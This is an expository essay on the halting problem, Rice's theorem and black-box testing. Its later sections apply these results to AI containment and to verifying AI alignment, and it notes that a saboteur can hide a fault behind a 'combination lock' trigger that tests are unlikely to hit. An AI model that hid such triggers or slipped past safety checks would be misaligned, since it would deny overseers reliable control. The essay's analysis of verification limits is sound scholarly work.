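# The halting problem as a limit on proving what programs do, and whether people, evolution or self-improvement escape it

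## What is the halting problem, and why can no program solve it?

The halting problem is the task of telling, for any computer program and any input, whether the program eventually stops when run on that input. A program is a finite list of exact instructions, and an input is whatever the program starts from, such as a number, a text, or the text of another program. The answer is sometimes obvious. A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, while one whose only instruction is to repeat that same instruction never does. Many programs are harder to judge, such as one that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, checks whether each is the sum of two primes, and stops at the first that is not. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number above 2 is such a sum. The program is only a few lines long, but it stops if and only if the conjecture is false, so telling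 whether it stops would settle the conjecture.

No program can solve the halting problem, which follows from ideas the British mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. Any program offered as a solution gives a wrong answer or no answer in at least one case, however fast the machine or clever the programmer. The proof is short, but it needs an exact definition of a program, which Turing developed while working on a question about logic.

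### Hilbert's decision problem

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would take any formula of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some") and determine in finitely many steps whether it is valid, meaning true however its terms are interpreted. They called this the Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem", and considered it the main problem of mathematical logic. Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann compared such a procedure to the philosophers' stone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* explains that a mathematician who fails to find a proof doesn't know whether none exists or whether she has overlooked it, and a decision procedure would remove that doubt.

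Others doubted that anyone would find it. G. H. Hardy told a Cambridge audience in 1928 that he expected no such set of rules, and thought this fortunate, since with one "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". John von Neumann also had doubts, but admitted he had no clue how to prove it impossible.

Writing down a method is enough to show that one exists, because people will recognise it as a method, but proving that none exists means ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. That requires a definition of "method". *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the informal notion four conditions: the method consists of finitely many exact instructions; carried out without error, it gives the result in finitely many steps; a person could carry it out with pencil and paper; and it demands no insight or ingenuity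 from that person. The last condition is too vague to use in a proof. Max Newman, whose 1935 Cambridge lectures on the subject Turing attended, later recalled describing such a process as purely mechanical, and perhaps even adding that a machine could do it.

### Turing's machines

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) begins from a person doing sums on squared paper, at a time when "computer" was the name of a job. His machine replaces the paper with a single tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of finitely many states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a fixed table lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states that prints 010101… for ever.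 In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves right and enters state 2; in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and enters state 1.

A Turing machine has as much tape and time as it needs, while real computers have limited memory and time. This makes impossibility results stronger, because if a machine with unlimited memory can't do a task, no computer that people could build can do it either.

Turing then observed that a table of rules can be written as text. He wrote each table as a string of letters and turned the letters into digits, so that every machine had a number. He designed a universal machine that reads another machine's description from its tape, looks up the rule for that machine's current state and symbol, writes down the result, and repeats. It can do whatever any Turing machine can do, much as one laptop can run a word processor or a chess program. A program can therefore take any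 program as input, including itself.

### Why these machines stand for every method

Alonzo Church, at Princeton, published a proof that the Entscheidungsproblem is unsolvable a few months before Turing did. He defined computability using a quite different formalism, based on repeated substitution, and Turing showed that the two definitions pick out the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can work out whatever a person can work out by following fixed rules. A function or question is *computable* if some Turing machine always halts with the right answer to it.

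Nobody can prove the thesis in the ordinary way, because one side of it is an informal idea. Part of the evidence for it is that every serious attempt to define rule-following calculation has ended with the same class of functions. The logician Georg Kreisel was unimpressed, and asked what rules out a systematic error common to all these attempts. His worry has a precedent. In the 1920s one might have thought that a narrower class, the primitive recursive functions, contained every calculable function, until Ackermann described one outside it.

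Turing's direct argument seems to deserve more weight, because it starts from what a person with pencil and paper can do. Such a person can take in only a limited amount at a glance. Turing's example was that nobody can tell two long rows of 9s apart without counting. The number of relevant states of mind is also finite, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to distinguish. If "state of mind" seems too vague, the argument also works for a person who stops after every step, leaves a note on how to continue, and forgets everything. The note then replaces the state of mind, and a machine can follow notes. Kurt Gödel, who had found Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory, accepted Turing's. No one has since produced a rule-following procedure that a Turing machine cannot carry out.

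The Church–Turing thesis is only about what can be computed by following rules. Someone can consistently accept it and still believe that human insight, or some physical process, can solve problems that no Turing machine can.

### The proof

To *decide* a question, in the technical sense, is to give a correct yes or no, in finite time, on every instance of it. Suppose that someone offers a program H that decides halting. Given a program p and an input x, H(p, x) always comes back with "halts" or "runs forever", and is always right. Using H as a component, anyone can write this program:

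```
D(p):
    if H(p, p) = "halts":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

D takes the text of a program p and calls H(p, p) to check whether p halts when given its own text. If H returns yes, D loops forever, and if H returns no, D halts. When D is run on its own text, it first calls H(D, D) to check whether that same run will halt.

- If H answers "halts", D loops forever, so H was wrong.
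- If H answers "runs forever", D stops, so H was wrong.

H has no third answer. If it never answers, D runs forever, and H still fails because a decider must always answer. So no program H decides halting.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of digits. Suppose a table has a row for every program and a column for every program's text used as input, and each cell records whether that program halts on that text. The diagonal cells show what each program does with its own text. D does the opposite of what each diagonal cell records, so it differs from the first program in the first column, from the second in the second, and so on. D therefore matches no row, and since every program has a row, D is not a program. Everything in D except H is trivial to write, so H can't be a program either.

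For example, let H₁₀₀₀ be a deliberately poor tester that runs p on x for 1,000 steps, answers "halts" if p has stopped by then, and otherwise answers "runs forever". Suppose D is built from H₁₀₀₀ and run on itself. H₁₀₀₀ starts to simulate that same run. The simulated D can't finish within 1,000 steps, because it must first make its own call to H₁₀₀₀, and a run can't contain a complete simulation of itself and then continue for more steps. H₁₀₀₀ therefore answers "runs forever", and D then stops, which makes the answer wrong. A tester with a limit of a billion steps would run this D until it stopped and answer correctly, but it would be wrong about the new D built from it, which stops a little after the billionth step.

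A proof this short can make readers suspicious. When the computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a version for ordinary programs in *The Computer Journal* in 1965, several people disagreed with him in the same volume, according to the historian of computing Daylight. Turing had anticipated this reaction. He considered a direct proof by reversal perfectly sound, but set it aside because it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

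### What Turing himself proved

The argument with H and D is not in Turing's paper, and neither is the word "halt". In *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) compared Turing's paper with the many textbooks that credit it with both. Turing wanted machines that print the endless digits of a number, so he considered a machine good if it never stopped producing digits. He called such machines circle-free, and asked whether any machine could determine whether a given machine is circle-free.

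He supposed that such a tester exists and imagined a machine M that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the tester to pick out those that describe circle-free machines. M prints the first digit of the first such machine's output, the second digit of the second's, and so on. Each stage finishes, so M is itself circle-free. But M eventually reaches its own number. If M is the fiftieth machine on the list, it must print the fiftieth digit of its own output, and its only instruction for finding that digit is to work out what M prints fiftieth, so it never prints the digit. This means M isn't circle-free, which is a contradiction, so the tester cannot exist.

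From this Turing derived that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a 0. Hamkins and Nenu point out that this is very nearly the halting problem, because if a program prints a special symbol only just before it stops, asking whether it halts is the same as asking whether it prints that symbol. A later result, Rice's theorem, shows that no machine can answer nearly any other question about what programs do for every program, either. Turing then constructed, for each machine, a logical formula that is provable if and only if the machine prints a 0. A method for deciding whether any formula is provable would therefore also decide whether any machine prints a 0, so Hilbert's problem has no solution.

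In 1952, Stephen Kleene stated the problem in terms of machines that eventually stop and gave the self-referential proof. The name "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis's 1958 textbook. *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) also credits Kleene with the first statement and Davis with the name. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that Turing "essentially proved" the result, which seems fair, since getting from his result about printing to the one about halting needs no new idea.

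### Yes is easier than no

We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. This method *semi-decides* the halting problem, meaning that it answers yes in finite time whenever yes is correct but may run forever otherwise. If a program is still running after a year, we can't tell from that whether it will stop the next day or never.

No procedure can semi-decide non-halting, which would mean announcing in finite time, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. Suppose such a procedure existed. We could run it alongside the program under test, alternating one step of each. In finite time, either the program would stop or the procedure would announce that it never will. Together, the two runs would decide whether any program halts, which no program can do.

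Some endless runs can be detected by keeping a record of the machine's earlier steps. If the machine returns to exactly the same state, with the same tape and the same scanned square, it must repeat what it did before. Hamkins and Nenu locate the difficulty in the runs that go on without repeating. If Goldbach was right, the search for a counterexample is one of these, since the numbers keep growing. Some non-repeating runs are easy to recognise, such as that of a program whose code simply makes it count upwards for ever, but no single procedure can recognise every endless run that doesn't repeat.

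### The order of "for every" and "there is"

The theorem has the form "for every … there is …", and much of the confusion about it comes from turning these words round. Compare two statements:

1. For every tester, there is a program and an input on which that tester fails.
2. There is a program and an input on which every tester fails.

The diagonal argument proves statement 1. Statement 2 is false, which two simple testers are enough to show. One always answers "halts", and the other always answers "runs forever". For any given program and input, the program either halts or doesn't, so one of the two testers is right about that case.

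The same holds for any finite collection of cases. Given a thousand programs with their inputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers. One of those lists is correct, and some program stores that list and looks up each answer in it. The problem becomes unsolvable only when a single program has to cover infinitely many cases. Turing wrote in 1936 that it might be possible to calculate any given number of figures of the sequence that records which machines are circle-free, "but not by a uniform process". After enough figures had been calculated, an essentially new method would be needed to get more.

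The D built from H₁₀₀₀ halts, and a paragraph of reasoning was enough to show it, so D isn't inherently hard to analyze. H₁₀₀₀ fails on it because D was built from H₁₀₀₀, and other testers easily get the right answer.

The argument against statement 2 shows that one of the two stubborn testers is right about the Goldbach program, but not which one. A person who tosses a coin and says "runs forever" may well be right without having any proof. Guessing correctly is different from establishing the answer for a particular program, either by proof or by watching it stop. Both are different from having a method that works for every program, which is the only one of the three that the theorem rules out.

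Arguments that something escapes the limit, or that the limit makes some piece of software unknowable, tend to get this point wrong. A mathematician who settles a case that one program couldn't settle hasn't shown that she can do what no program can, because another program may settle the same case. Nor does Turing's result imply that it is hopeless, or even hard, to find out whether a particular piece of code will stop.

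### Gödel's theorem from the halting problem

Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, five years before Turing's paper. Fenner (2007), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, summarizes the theorem as saying that any commonly used mathematical system contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute. Gödel's original proof dealt with one system, that of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Turing's machines made it possible to state the theorem for formal theories in general, because they gave an exact meaning to the requirement that proofs be mechanically checkable.

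The halting problem gives a quick proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The proof starts by supposing that some theory of whole-number arithmetic, whose proofs a program can check, is both *sound* and *complete*. Sound means that it never proves anything false, and complete means that for every statement in its language it proves either the statement or its negation. Such a theory can express questions about halting, because a run that halts has a finite record that a number can encode. "This program halts" then becomes "there is a number that encodes a halting run of this program". The handout *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem* shows how to write this as a formula using only addition, multiplication, order and the usual logical signs.

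Now, as Scott Aaronson argues in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, halting would be decidable. To find out whether a program halts, go through all possible texts in order of length and check each one, until a proof turns up that the program halts or a proof that it runs forever. Completeness guarantees that one of them will turn up, and soundness that its conclusion is true. But nothing decides halting, so no theory of this kind is both sound and complete. (Gödel's own proof assumed something weaker than soundness, and J. Barkley Rosser later got by with mere consistency, which means that the theory never proves both a statement and its negation.)

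The same construction gives a true statement that a given sound theory T cannot prove. D is built as before, but it searches through T's proofs instead of using H. When run on its own text, D loops forever if it finds a proof that it halts, and stops if it finds a proof that it runs forever. Either proof would therefore have a false conclusion. Since T is sound, neither proof exists, and D searches forever. So "D runs forever on its own text" is true, but T cannot prove it. *Incompleteness via the halting problem* (Avigad, 2005) explains Gödel's own unprovable sentence in a similar way.

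Turing remarked that if Gödel's result had come out the other way, so that every formula or its negation had a proof, a machine listing all the proofs would have solved the Entscheidungsproblem at once. Gödel's 1931 theorem was already enough to show that the Entscheidungsproblem is unsolvable, but nobody said so in print until Davis did in 1965.

As with testers, for every sound theory of this kind there is a true statement about halting that it cannot prove, but no such statement is unprovable in all of them. Adding "D runs forever on its own text" to T as a new axiom gives a stronger theory that is still sound and proves the statement in one line. The stronger theory has its own version of D, and it cannot prove that this new program runs forever on its own text.

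## Can any procedure check what every program will do?

People who run a program usually want to know more than whether it stops. A bank wants to know whether its software ever pays the same invoice twice, and someone who downloads a game may want to know whether it will delete their files. No program can answer such questions about every program. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved this for nearly every question about what programs do.

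### Rice's theorem

A *behavioural property* of a program is one that depends only on the program's result for each input, where running forever counts as a result. If two programs give the same result for every input, either both have the property or neither does, even if their code is different. "Outputs the square of its input" and "stops when the input is 7" are behavioural properties.

Rice's theorem is that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Logicians call such a question *undecidable*. If all programs have the property or none does, a checker can give the same answer every time. The theorem applies even to checkers that can read a program's whole code, not only to those that test it from outside.

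Rice worked with sets of numbers and the programs that list them. He concluded that no general method can extract any information about a set from the program that lists it. He showed that this is true even if we consider only programs that give an answer for every input. But he added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

The usual proof is a *reduction*, which turns every case of the halting problem into a case of the new question. Call the property B, and suppose that a program C decides it. Consider a program that loops forever on every input, and suppose that it lacks B. (If it has B, we can run the argument on the property of lacking B, which C also decides once we swap its answers.) Some other program, G, has B. Now take any program P and any input x, and write a new program:

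```
T(y):
    run P on x and ignore its output
    run G on y and output the result
```

If P halts on x, T then does exactly what G does for every y, so T has B. If P runs forever on x, T never gets past its first line and gives no output for any y, just like the looping program, so it lacks B. T therefore has B if and only if P halts on x. To find out whether P halts on x, we could write down T and give it to C, without running T. C would then decide the halting problem, so C can't exist.

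### Does this program ever delete the file?

The same trick works for a question that a computer's owner might actually ask. Given P and x, write this program:

```
T:
    simulate P on x
    delete the file
```

T has to simulate P because P might contain a delete command of its own. The simulator works out P's steps without carrying out its commands on the real disk, so T deletes the file if and only if P halts on x. A checker that was right about every program of this form could therefore be used to decide whether any given program halts on a given input.

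For instance, if P searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, anyone who could tell whether T is safe to run could also tell whether the conjecture is true.

This direct argument is a little more general than Rice's theorem, which strictly covers only final outputs. A program that deletes the file and then loops forever has no final output, and neither does one that just loops forever. We could count commands to the disk as outputs, but the direct argument makes this unnecessary.

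Whether a program deletes the file is semi-decidable, since we can run the program and watch the file. If the program takes inputs, we can run it on all of them side by side, a few steps at a time, and any deletion will eventually show up. But no procedure can confirm in every case that a program *never* deletes the file, and "never" is the answer people hope for to most safety questions.

This limit applies to prediction, though, and people can often prevent behavior they can't predict. An operating system that blocks every command to delete the file protects it from all programs, including T. It doesn't have to predict what a program will do, because it acts only when the command arrives.

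### What a checker can read off the code

Many properties of programs are not behavioural, such as a program's length or whether the word "delete" occurs in it. A checker can decide both by reading the program. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them because two programs with identical outputs can differ in both. It also doesn't apply to whether a program halts on a given input within 1,000 steps, which a checker can decide by running the program for up to that many steps.

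A property of the code can also settle a question about behaviour for some programs. Suppose that in some programming language the only way to delete a file is a delete command. Then a checker that approves only programs without that command never approves one that deletes a file. The checker is sound, but it also rejects harmless programs, including those whose delete command is in code that never runs. Determining in general which delete commands ever run would again require solving the halting problem.

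### The harming problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of reduction for a much larger claim. A superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, is a machine smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The paper models it as a program R that receives an input D, which may be as complex as the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. A function Harm(R, D) is supposed to return "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" otherwise. A guard called Control allows the run only if Harm returns "false".

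To show that no program computes Harm, they take any Turing machine T with an input I and build a program that runs T on I and then calls a routine that harms people. They treat T as cut off from the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone by itself. The combined program therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I. This is the same argument as the file example, with people in place of the file, and it is just as sound. The proof works for any exact definition of harm under which some routine counts as harmful.

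The theorem is about arbitrary programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate every Turing machine, that its inputs include everything such a machine could run on, and that its programming language contains an operation that harms people. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

These assumptions are too weak to support that conclusion. Suppose a program simulates whatever machine its input describes and then discards the result. It can simulate every Turing machine, and its language may well contain a harmful operation, but the program never uses that operation. Anyone who reads the program can see that it is harmless on every input. A system's actions can therefore be predictable even if it can compute anything a Turing machine can.

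The conclusion does follow for a system that runs any program in its input, including any harmful operations. No procedure can tell, for every input, whether that system will do harm. The theorem leaves open whether a very capable system has to be designed this way.

Their definition of containment is also demanding, because the guard must block what is harmful *and* allow everything else. A guard that blocks everything prevents all harm but fails the definition. Alfonseca and colleagues object that complete isolation would mean giving up the benefits of the machine. That's fair, but there are many guards between one that blocks everything and one that is always right. A guard could allow only the actions it can show to be harmless and block the rest, including those it can't work out in time. Its only mistakes would be blocking harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues are therefore right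 that even in the best case we must accept a small but positive error rate, but those errors don't have to include allowing something harmful.

They think formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. They argue that it can't help with machines that take in the state of the world and tackle epidemics or poverty. This may be right, but it is a forecast about engineering and doesn't follow from the halting problem. They also point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, and are confident for all practical purposes that these won't start a nuclear war.

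### Is safety a matter of behaviour alone?

Rice's theorem covers safety only if safety is a behavioural property. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that most of the qualities people want in machines are not behavioural. Fox uses "trait" for any set of Turing machines, such as those with ten states or those that are intelligent. A trait is *semantic* if, whenever a machine has it, so does every machine that computes the same function. All other traits are *syntactic*. Semantic traits are the behavioural properties discussed in this section, and Fox proves that Rice's theorem applies to them, so a semantic trait is undecidable if some machines have it and others lack it. The theorem doesn't apply to syntactic traits, some of which, like having ten states, are easy to decide.

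Fox thinks desirable traits are syntactic mainly because of speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year over every reply, he suggests, people would have thought it less intelligent, even if the replies were the same. He also imagines a self-driving bus full of schoolchildren, with less than a second to choose between going over a cliff and either of two collisions. A machine that usually deliberates for too long in such situations isn't moral, whatever answer it would eventually have reached. More generally, suppose a trait requires machines to answer within some computable time limit. For any machine with the trait, there is a slower one that computes the same function but wastes enough steps to exceed the limit. The slower machine lacks the trait, so the trait can't be semantic.

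For containment, Fox's reason is secrecy. A machine that never reveals a secret could be altered so that it first writes the secret in its memory, erases it, and then carries on as before. Its outputs would be the same, but anyone watching its memory could read the secret, so Fox would not call the altered machine contained. He accepts that containment is undecidable if it only means never producing harmful outputs, which is how he reads Alfonseca and colleagues. He considers the question open under his own definition, but suspects that containment is undecidable there too.

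Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, takes the opposite view, that safety is about "what the system does, not … its source code". Fox seems to be right, since people do care how long a machine takes and what it leaves in memory. But a question that Rice's theorem doesn't cover may still be undecidable. For example, "has an even number of states and halts on every input" is a syntactic trait, since a machine loses it when we add one idle state. It is still undecidable, because we can give any machine an even number of states before asking whether it always halts. Fox also proves that some syntactic traits are undecidable. If we add finitely many machines to those with an undecidable semantic trait, for instance, the new trait is undecidable too, because a checker for it could decide the original trait by keeping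 a list of the exceptions.

A time limit doesn't help either, at least for the most obvious kind of safety. Suppose we want programs that answer every question quickly and never harmfully. For any P and x, we can write a program that receives a question n characters long and simulates P on x for n steps. It gives a harmful answer if P has stopped by then, and a harmless one otherwise. This program is quick on every question, and it answers some question harmfully if and only if P halts on x. So if questions can be of any length, no procedure can decide which programs are both quick and harmless. The time limit makes this trait syntactic, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply, but the reduction still works.

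Fox's distinction is perhaps more useful as advice on what to ask for. He argues that people who want to prove that machines have the traits they desire must not describe those traits purely in terms of behaviour. The rule against delete commands is a small example. "Never deletes the file" is undecidable, while "never deletes the file, and contains no delete command" is easy to check in a language with no other way of deleting. However, the stricter requirement excludes some harmless programs.

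### From every program to this one

Two works from 2026 present the limit as an obstacle to making AI safe. In June, Gumbau Mezquita defined an alignment property as a set of functions that count as safe behaviour, and applied Rice's theorem to it. He concluded that no verifier can certify the safe behaviour of a general AI over an unlimited range of inputs. He also argued from Gödel that any theory adequate for reasoning about such a system must contain arithmetic, and will therefore leave some true statements about safety unproved.

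Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that no one can give general guarantees that AI systems will behave as intended in open-ended use, partly because verification has computational limits. Verification is undecidable for sufficiently expressive programs. Even for some quite simple neural networks, checking a simple property is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

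Gumbau Mezquita presents his result as being about whether an algorithm can decide if a fixed system has a fixed safety property. Rice's theorem does not bear on that question. As with halting, either an algorithm that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is right about any single system. People want to know which one is right, and whether anyone can prove it. The verifier that Gumbau Mezquita shows to be impossible would have to handle every program. His argument from Gödel has the same gap, because the true statements that a theory fails to prove need not include the one about this particular system.

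Even when no procedure can check every program for a property, we can sometimes prove that a particular program has it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that looks at a picture and outputs a number for its confidence that the picture shows a cat. The number should lie between 0 and 1, but nothing in the network guarantees this. "Never outputs a number outside the range from 0 to 1" is a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, so it is undecidable. But we can add a last step that replaces any number above 1 with 1 and any number below 0 with 0. The new program has the property for every possible picture, and we can prove this without understanding the network.

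Melo and colleagues generalise the idea. If we start with components that provably have a property, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it, then everything we build has that property, and there is no limit to how many such systems we can build. They stress that undecidability applies to an *arbitrary* AI, and recommend building systems with guarantees from the start rather than trying to verify them afterwards. Their logic is right, but harm to people is far harder to define than a range of numbers, and they acknowledge that defining the property would be the main difficulty in practice.

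Both works from 2026 make similar concessions. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that narrow systems can have safety certificates, and that checking one fixed finite system is possible in principle. He writes that whether a particular system ever fails is an empirical question that no universal theorem can answer in advance. Großmann says that the results he cites are about the worst case and don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. He still thinks the worst case is the right standard for a general guarantee, because such a guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases too.

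But a guarantee about one system must cover the rare *situations* that system might meet, while the worst case in Rice's theorem is a rare *system*, such as one built around a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. A proof that a particular program sorts every list covers even the strangest list, although no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. Großmann has a better objection to Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to prove safety using a mathematical model of the world. Such a proof is only as good as the model, and an accurate model of an open and changing world is a lot to assume. This objection seems right, and it would be just as serious if the halting problem were solvable.

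*Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), lists Rice's theorem and the result on containment among the limits of deduction, and concludes that such limits rule out 100% guarantees of security. Taken literally, this is too strong. Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that gives a correct verdict on every program, and we have a complete guarantee about the cat program's range of outputs. The survey also warns that some impossibility theorems rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use, but it lists the containment result as proved, without qualification.

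The step from all programs to the one at hand is more reasonable when whoever runs the checker can't choose which programs it receives. An app store has to check whatever people submit, and someone who knows how its checker works can write a program that the checker gets wrong or can't settle. The store is safest if it refuses anything it can't clear. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that if our task were to take some highly intelligent machine as given and work out how to control it, "we would be toast". Russell meant that this isn't our task, because people choose what to build. Fox worries that the choice is becoming less real, since developers understand so little of how their most advanced systems work that the machines might as well have come from outer space. For a system like that, there may be no proof of safety that anyone can find. But this would be because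 of how people built it, and we can't tell from Rice's theorem how hard a proof would be to find.

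## Does a checker do better by reading the code than by testing a black box?

An app store that checks programs has their code, but a telephone company that buys a switch may only be able to press keys and see what happens. The switch is a *black box*, a system that people can give inputs to and observe, but whose inner workings they can't read. People sometimes also call a long and baffling program a black box, even when they can read its code, but checking such a program is hard for a different reason. Rice's theorem limits what the store can determine from code. The telephone company's difficulty has nothing to do with halting, and it would remain even if the switch always responded within a millisecond.

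### Why passing tests proves so little

This program is supposed to double a number:

```
F(n):
    if n = 8,317,046,925,510,338,274:
        delete the file
    else:
        output 2 × n
```

Anyone who reads this program sees the problem at once, but a tester who can only enter numbers will find it only by entering the one number that triggers it. Finitely many tests can't establish a claim about infinitely many inputs, because for any finite set of tests, some program passes them all and misbehaves on an input outside the set.

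If inputs are limited to 64 bits, there are 2⁶⁴ of them, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, trying them all takes about 585 years. If only one input is bad, a year of random testing has roughly a 1 in 585 chance of finding it. A million such testers in parallel could try every input in about five hours, but if the program took two 64-bit numbers, they would need about ten million billion years.

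Even trying every input is conclusive only if the device has no memory, because a device that remembers earlier inputs may respond differently to the same input the next time. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N inputs, a faulty device may behave perfectly for N inputs and then go wrong. A tester therefore has to assume something about the device.

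### What a bound on the number of states changes

In 1956 Edward Moore published a set of thought experiments on machines with finitely many internal states. A simple turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a visitor pushing through locks it again. Moore proved that for any experiments on a machine, some other machine would have given the same results. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that experiments can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. For example, a turnstile might work for 10,000 visitors and then jam. It needs more than 10,000 states to do this, but a counter with only 14 bits of memory can provide them.

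If the tester knows a limit on the number of states, finitely many tests can be enough. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) uses the fact that if two machines with at most n states ever behave differently, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs reveals the difference. It assumes that the tester knows all the possible inputs and can reset the machine to its initial state, and that the machine's behaviour involves no chance. The tester can then try every sequence of 2n − 1 inputs, and the results determine how the machine will respond to any sequence, however long. A turnstile with two inputs and at most two states requires eight sequences of three inputs. With the same two inputs and a limit of 30 states, there are 2⁵⁹ sequences, and trying them all would take about 18 years at a billion sequences a second.

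Cleverer tests can reduce this number, but not by enough, as Moore's example of a combination lock shows. The lock has n states in a row. In each state, one input moves it to the next state and every other input sends it back to the start. Only the last state does anything unusual, such as refusing all further inputs. Suppose a device never does this, and a tester wants to rule out that it is such a lock. If the tester stops before trying some sequence of n − 1 inputs, a lock with that sequence as its combination would have responded in the same way. With p possible inputs there are pⁿ⁻¹ combinations, and each key press completes at most one of them. A lock with ten keys and only 20 states has 10¹⁹ combinations, so a tester needs about 317 years at a billion presses a second.

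Someone with a diagram of the lock can follow the arrows and see in seconds whether the last state is reachable. Someone who knows the combination can show the fault by entering 19 digits. Only a tester who has no diagram and is trying to show that there is no fault needs exponentially many tests.

### Testing against a design

Testers often have a design that the device is supposed to follow. In the 1970s Vasilevskii and Chow independently found test suites for this situation. Their tests bring the device to each state in the design, try every input there, and then apply further inputs to check that it has reached the right next state. If the device may have k more states than the design, the tests must also include all sequences of up to k extra inputs, in case a combination lock starts at one of the states. According to Yannakakis in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, this multiplies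 the length of the tests by dᵏ, where d is the number of possible inputs.

*Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) gives an upper bound of n² · pᵐ⁻ⁿ⁺¹ test cases for a design with n states, a device with at most m states, and p inputs. For a design with ten states and ten inputs, the bound is 1,000 test cases if the device has no extra states and ten trillion if it may have up to ten extra.

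Vaandrager and Melse note that it is unrealistic to assume a device has only a few extra states, because every extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. They suggest assuming that every state of the device can be reached by one of a few known input sequences followed by at most k more inputs. The number of states this allows grows exponentially with k. They prove that some existing test suites, including that of Vasilevskii and Chow, are conclusive under this assumption, so those tests prove more than was previously known. But testing can't confirm the assumption, and a lock with a long enough combination violates it.

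Peled and colleagues wanted to check whether a system meets a single requirement, such as never getting stuck, without having its design. Their method builds a provisional state diagram of the device from the tests so far, then searches the diagram for a way to break the requirement. If it finds one, the tester tries it on the device. Either the device breaks the requirement, or the diagram was wrong and the method corrects it. If the diagram contains no violation, the tester uses Vasilevskii and Chow's tests to look for differences between the diagram and the device. Finding a fault takes time exponential in the device's actual size, but ruling out faults also takes time exponential in the gap between that size and the assumed maximum.

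Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, tested black-box checking on 77 models of real network protocols and controllers. When the method could learn the full model, it found violations with 3% of the queries needed when checking only the finished model. On one difficult set of industrial benchmarks, it found 96% of the safety violations, even though it couldn't always learn the full model. But the protocol models came from earlier attempts to learn real implementations by testing, so the benchmark can't include any faults those attempts missed. Pellen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure a learned model is correct without strong and usually unrealistic assumptions.

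Combination locks are rare among machines whose transitions are chosen at random. Peled and colleagues show that for almost all such machines, the number of tests needed to find a fault is only polynomial in the machine's size. This is reassuring about accidental faults but less so about sabotage, since someone who wants to hide a fault can build a combination lock.

### What code can confirm about every program

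Reading the diagram makes the lock easy, but the Rice–Shapiro theorem shows that, for programs in general, reading the code does not help a checker semi-decide a behavioural property. A checker semi-decides a property if it eventually accepts exactly the programs that have it. If a checker can do this by reading code, then each program with the property has a finite list of inputs and outputs that guarantees it, so every other program that gives those outputs for those inputs has the property too.

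One test can confirm that a program outputs 0 when the input is 7, because this property depends on the output for a single input. No finite list of inputs and outputs can guarantee that a program outputs 0 for every input, so no checker can confirm that property for every program that has it, even by reading the code.

The theorem follows from the fact that no procedure can semi-decide non-halting. Let f be a program with the property, and suppose that no finite part of its behaviour has it. (A finite part is a program that answers as f does on finitely many inputs and runs forever on the rest.) For any program P and input x, write:

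```
T(n):
    run P on x for n steps
    if P has stopped: loop forever
    else: output f(n)
```

Assume that no finite part of f's behaviour has the property. If P never stops, T behaves just like f and has the property. If P stops, T returns an output for only finitely many inputs, so it lacks the property. The checker would then accept T exactly when P runs forever, and so would semi-decide non-halting. No program can do that, so some finite part of f's behaviour must have the property.

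We still have to show that further answers can't take the property away. Suppose a finite list of answers has the property, but some program g, which gives all those answers and others too, lacks it. We could write a program that gives the answers on the list immediately and, for any other input, runs P on x and then runs g on that input. This program has the property exactly when P never stops on x, so the checker would again semi-decide non-halting.

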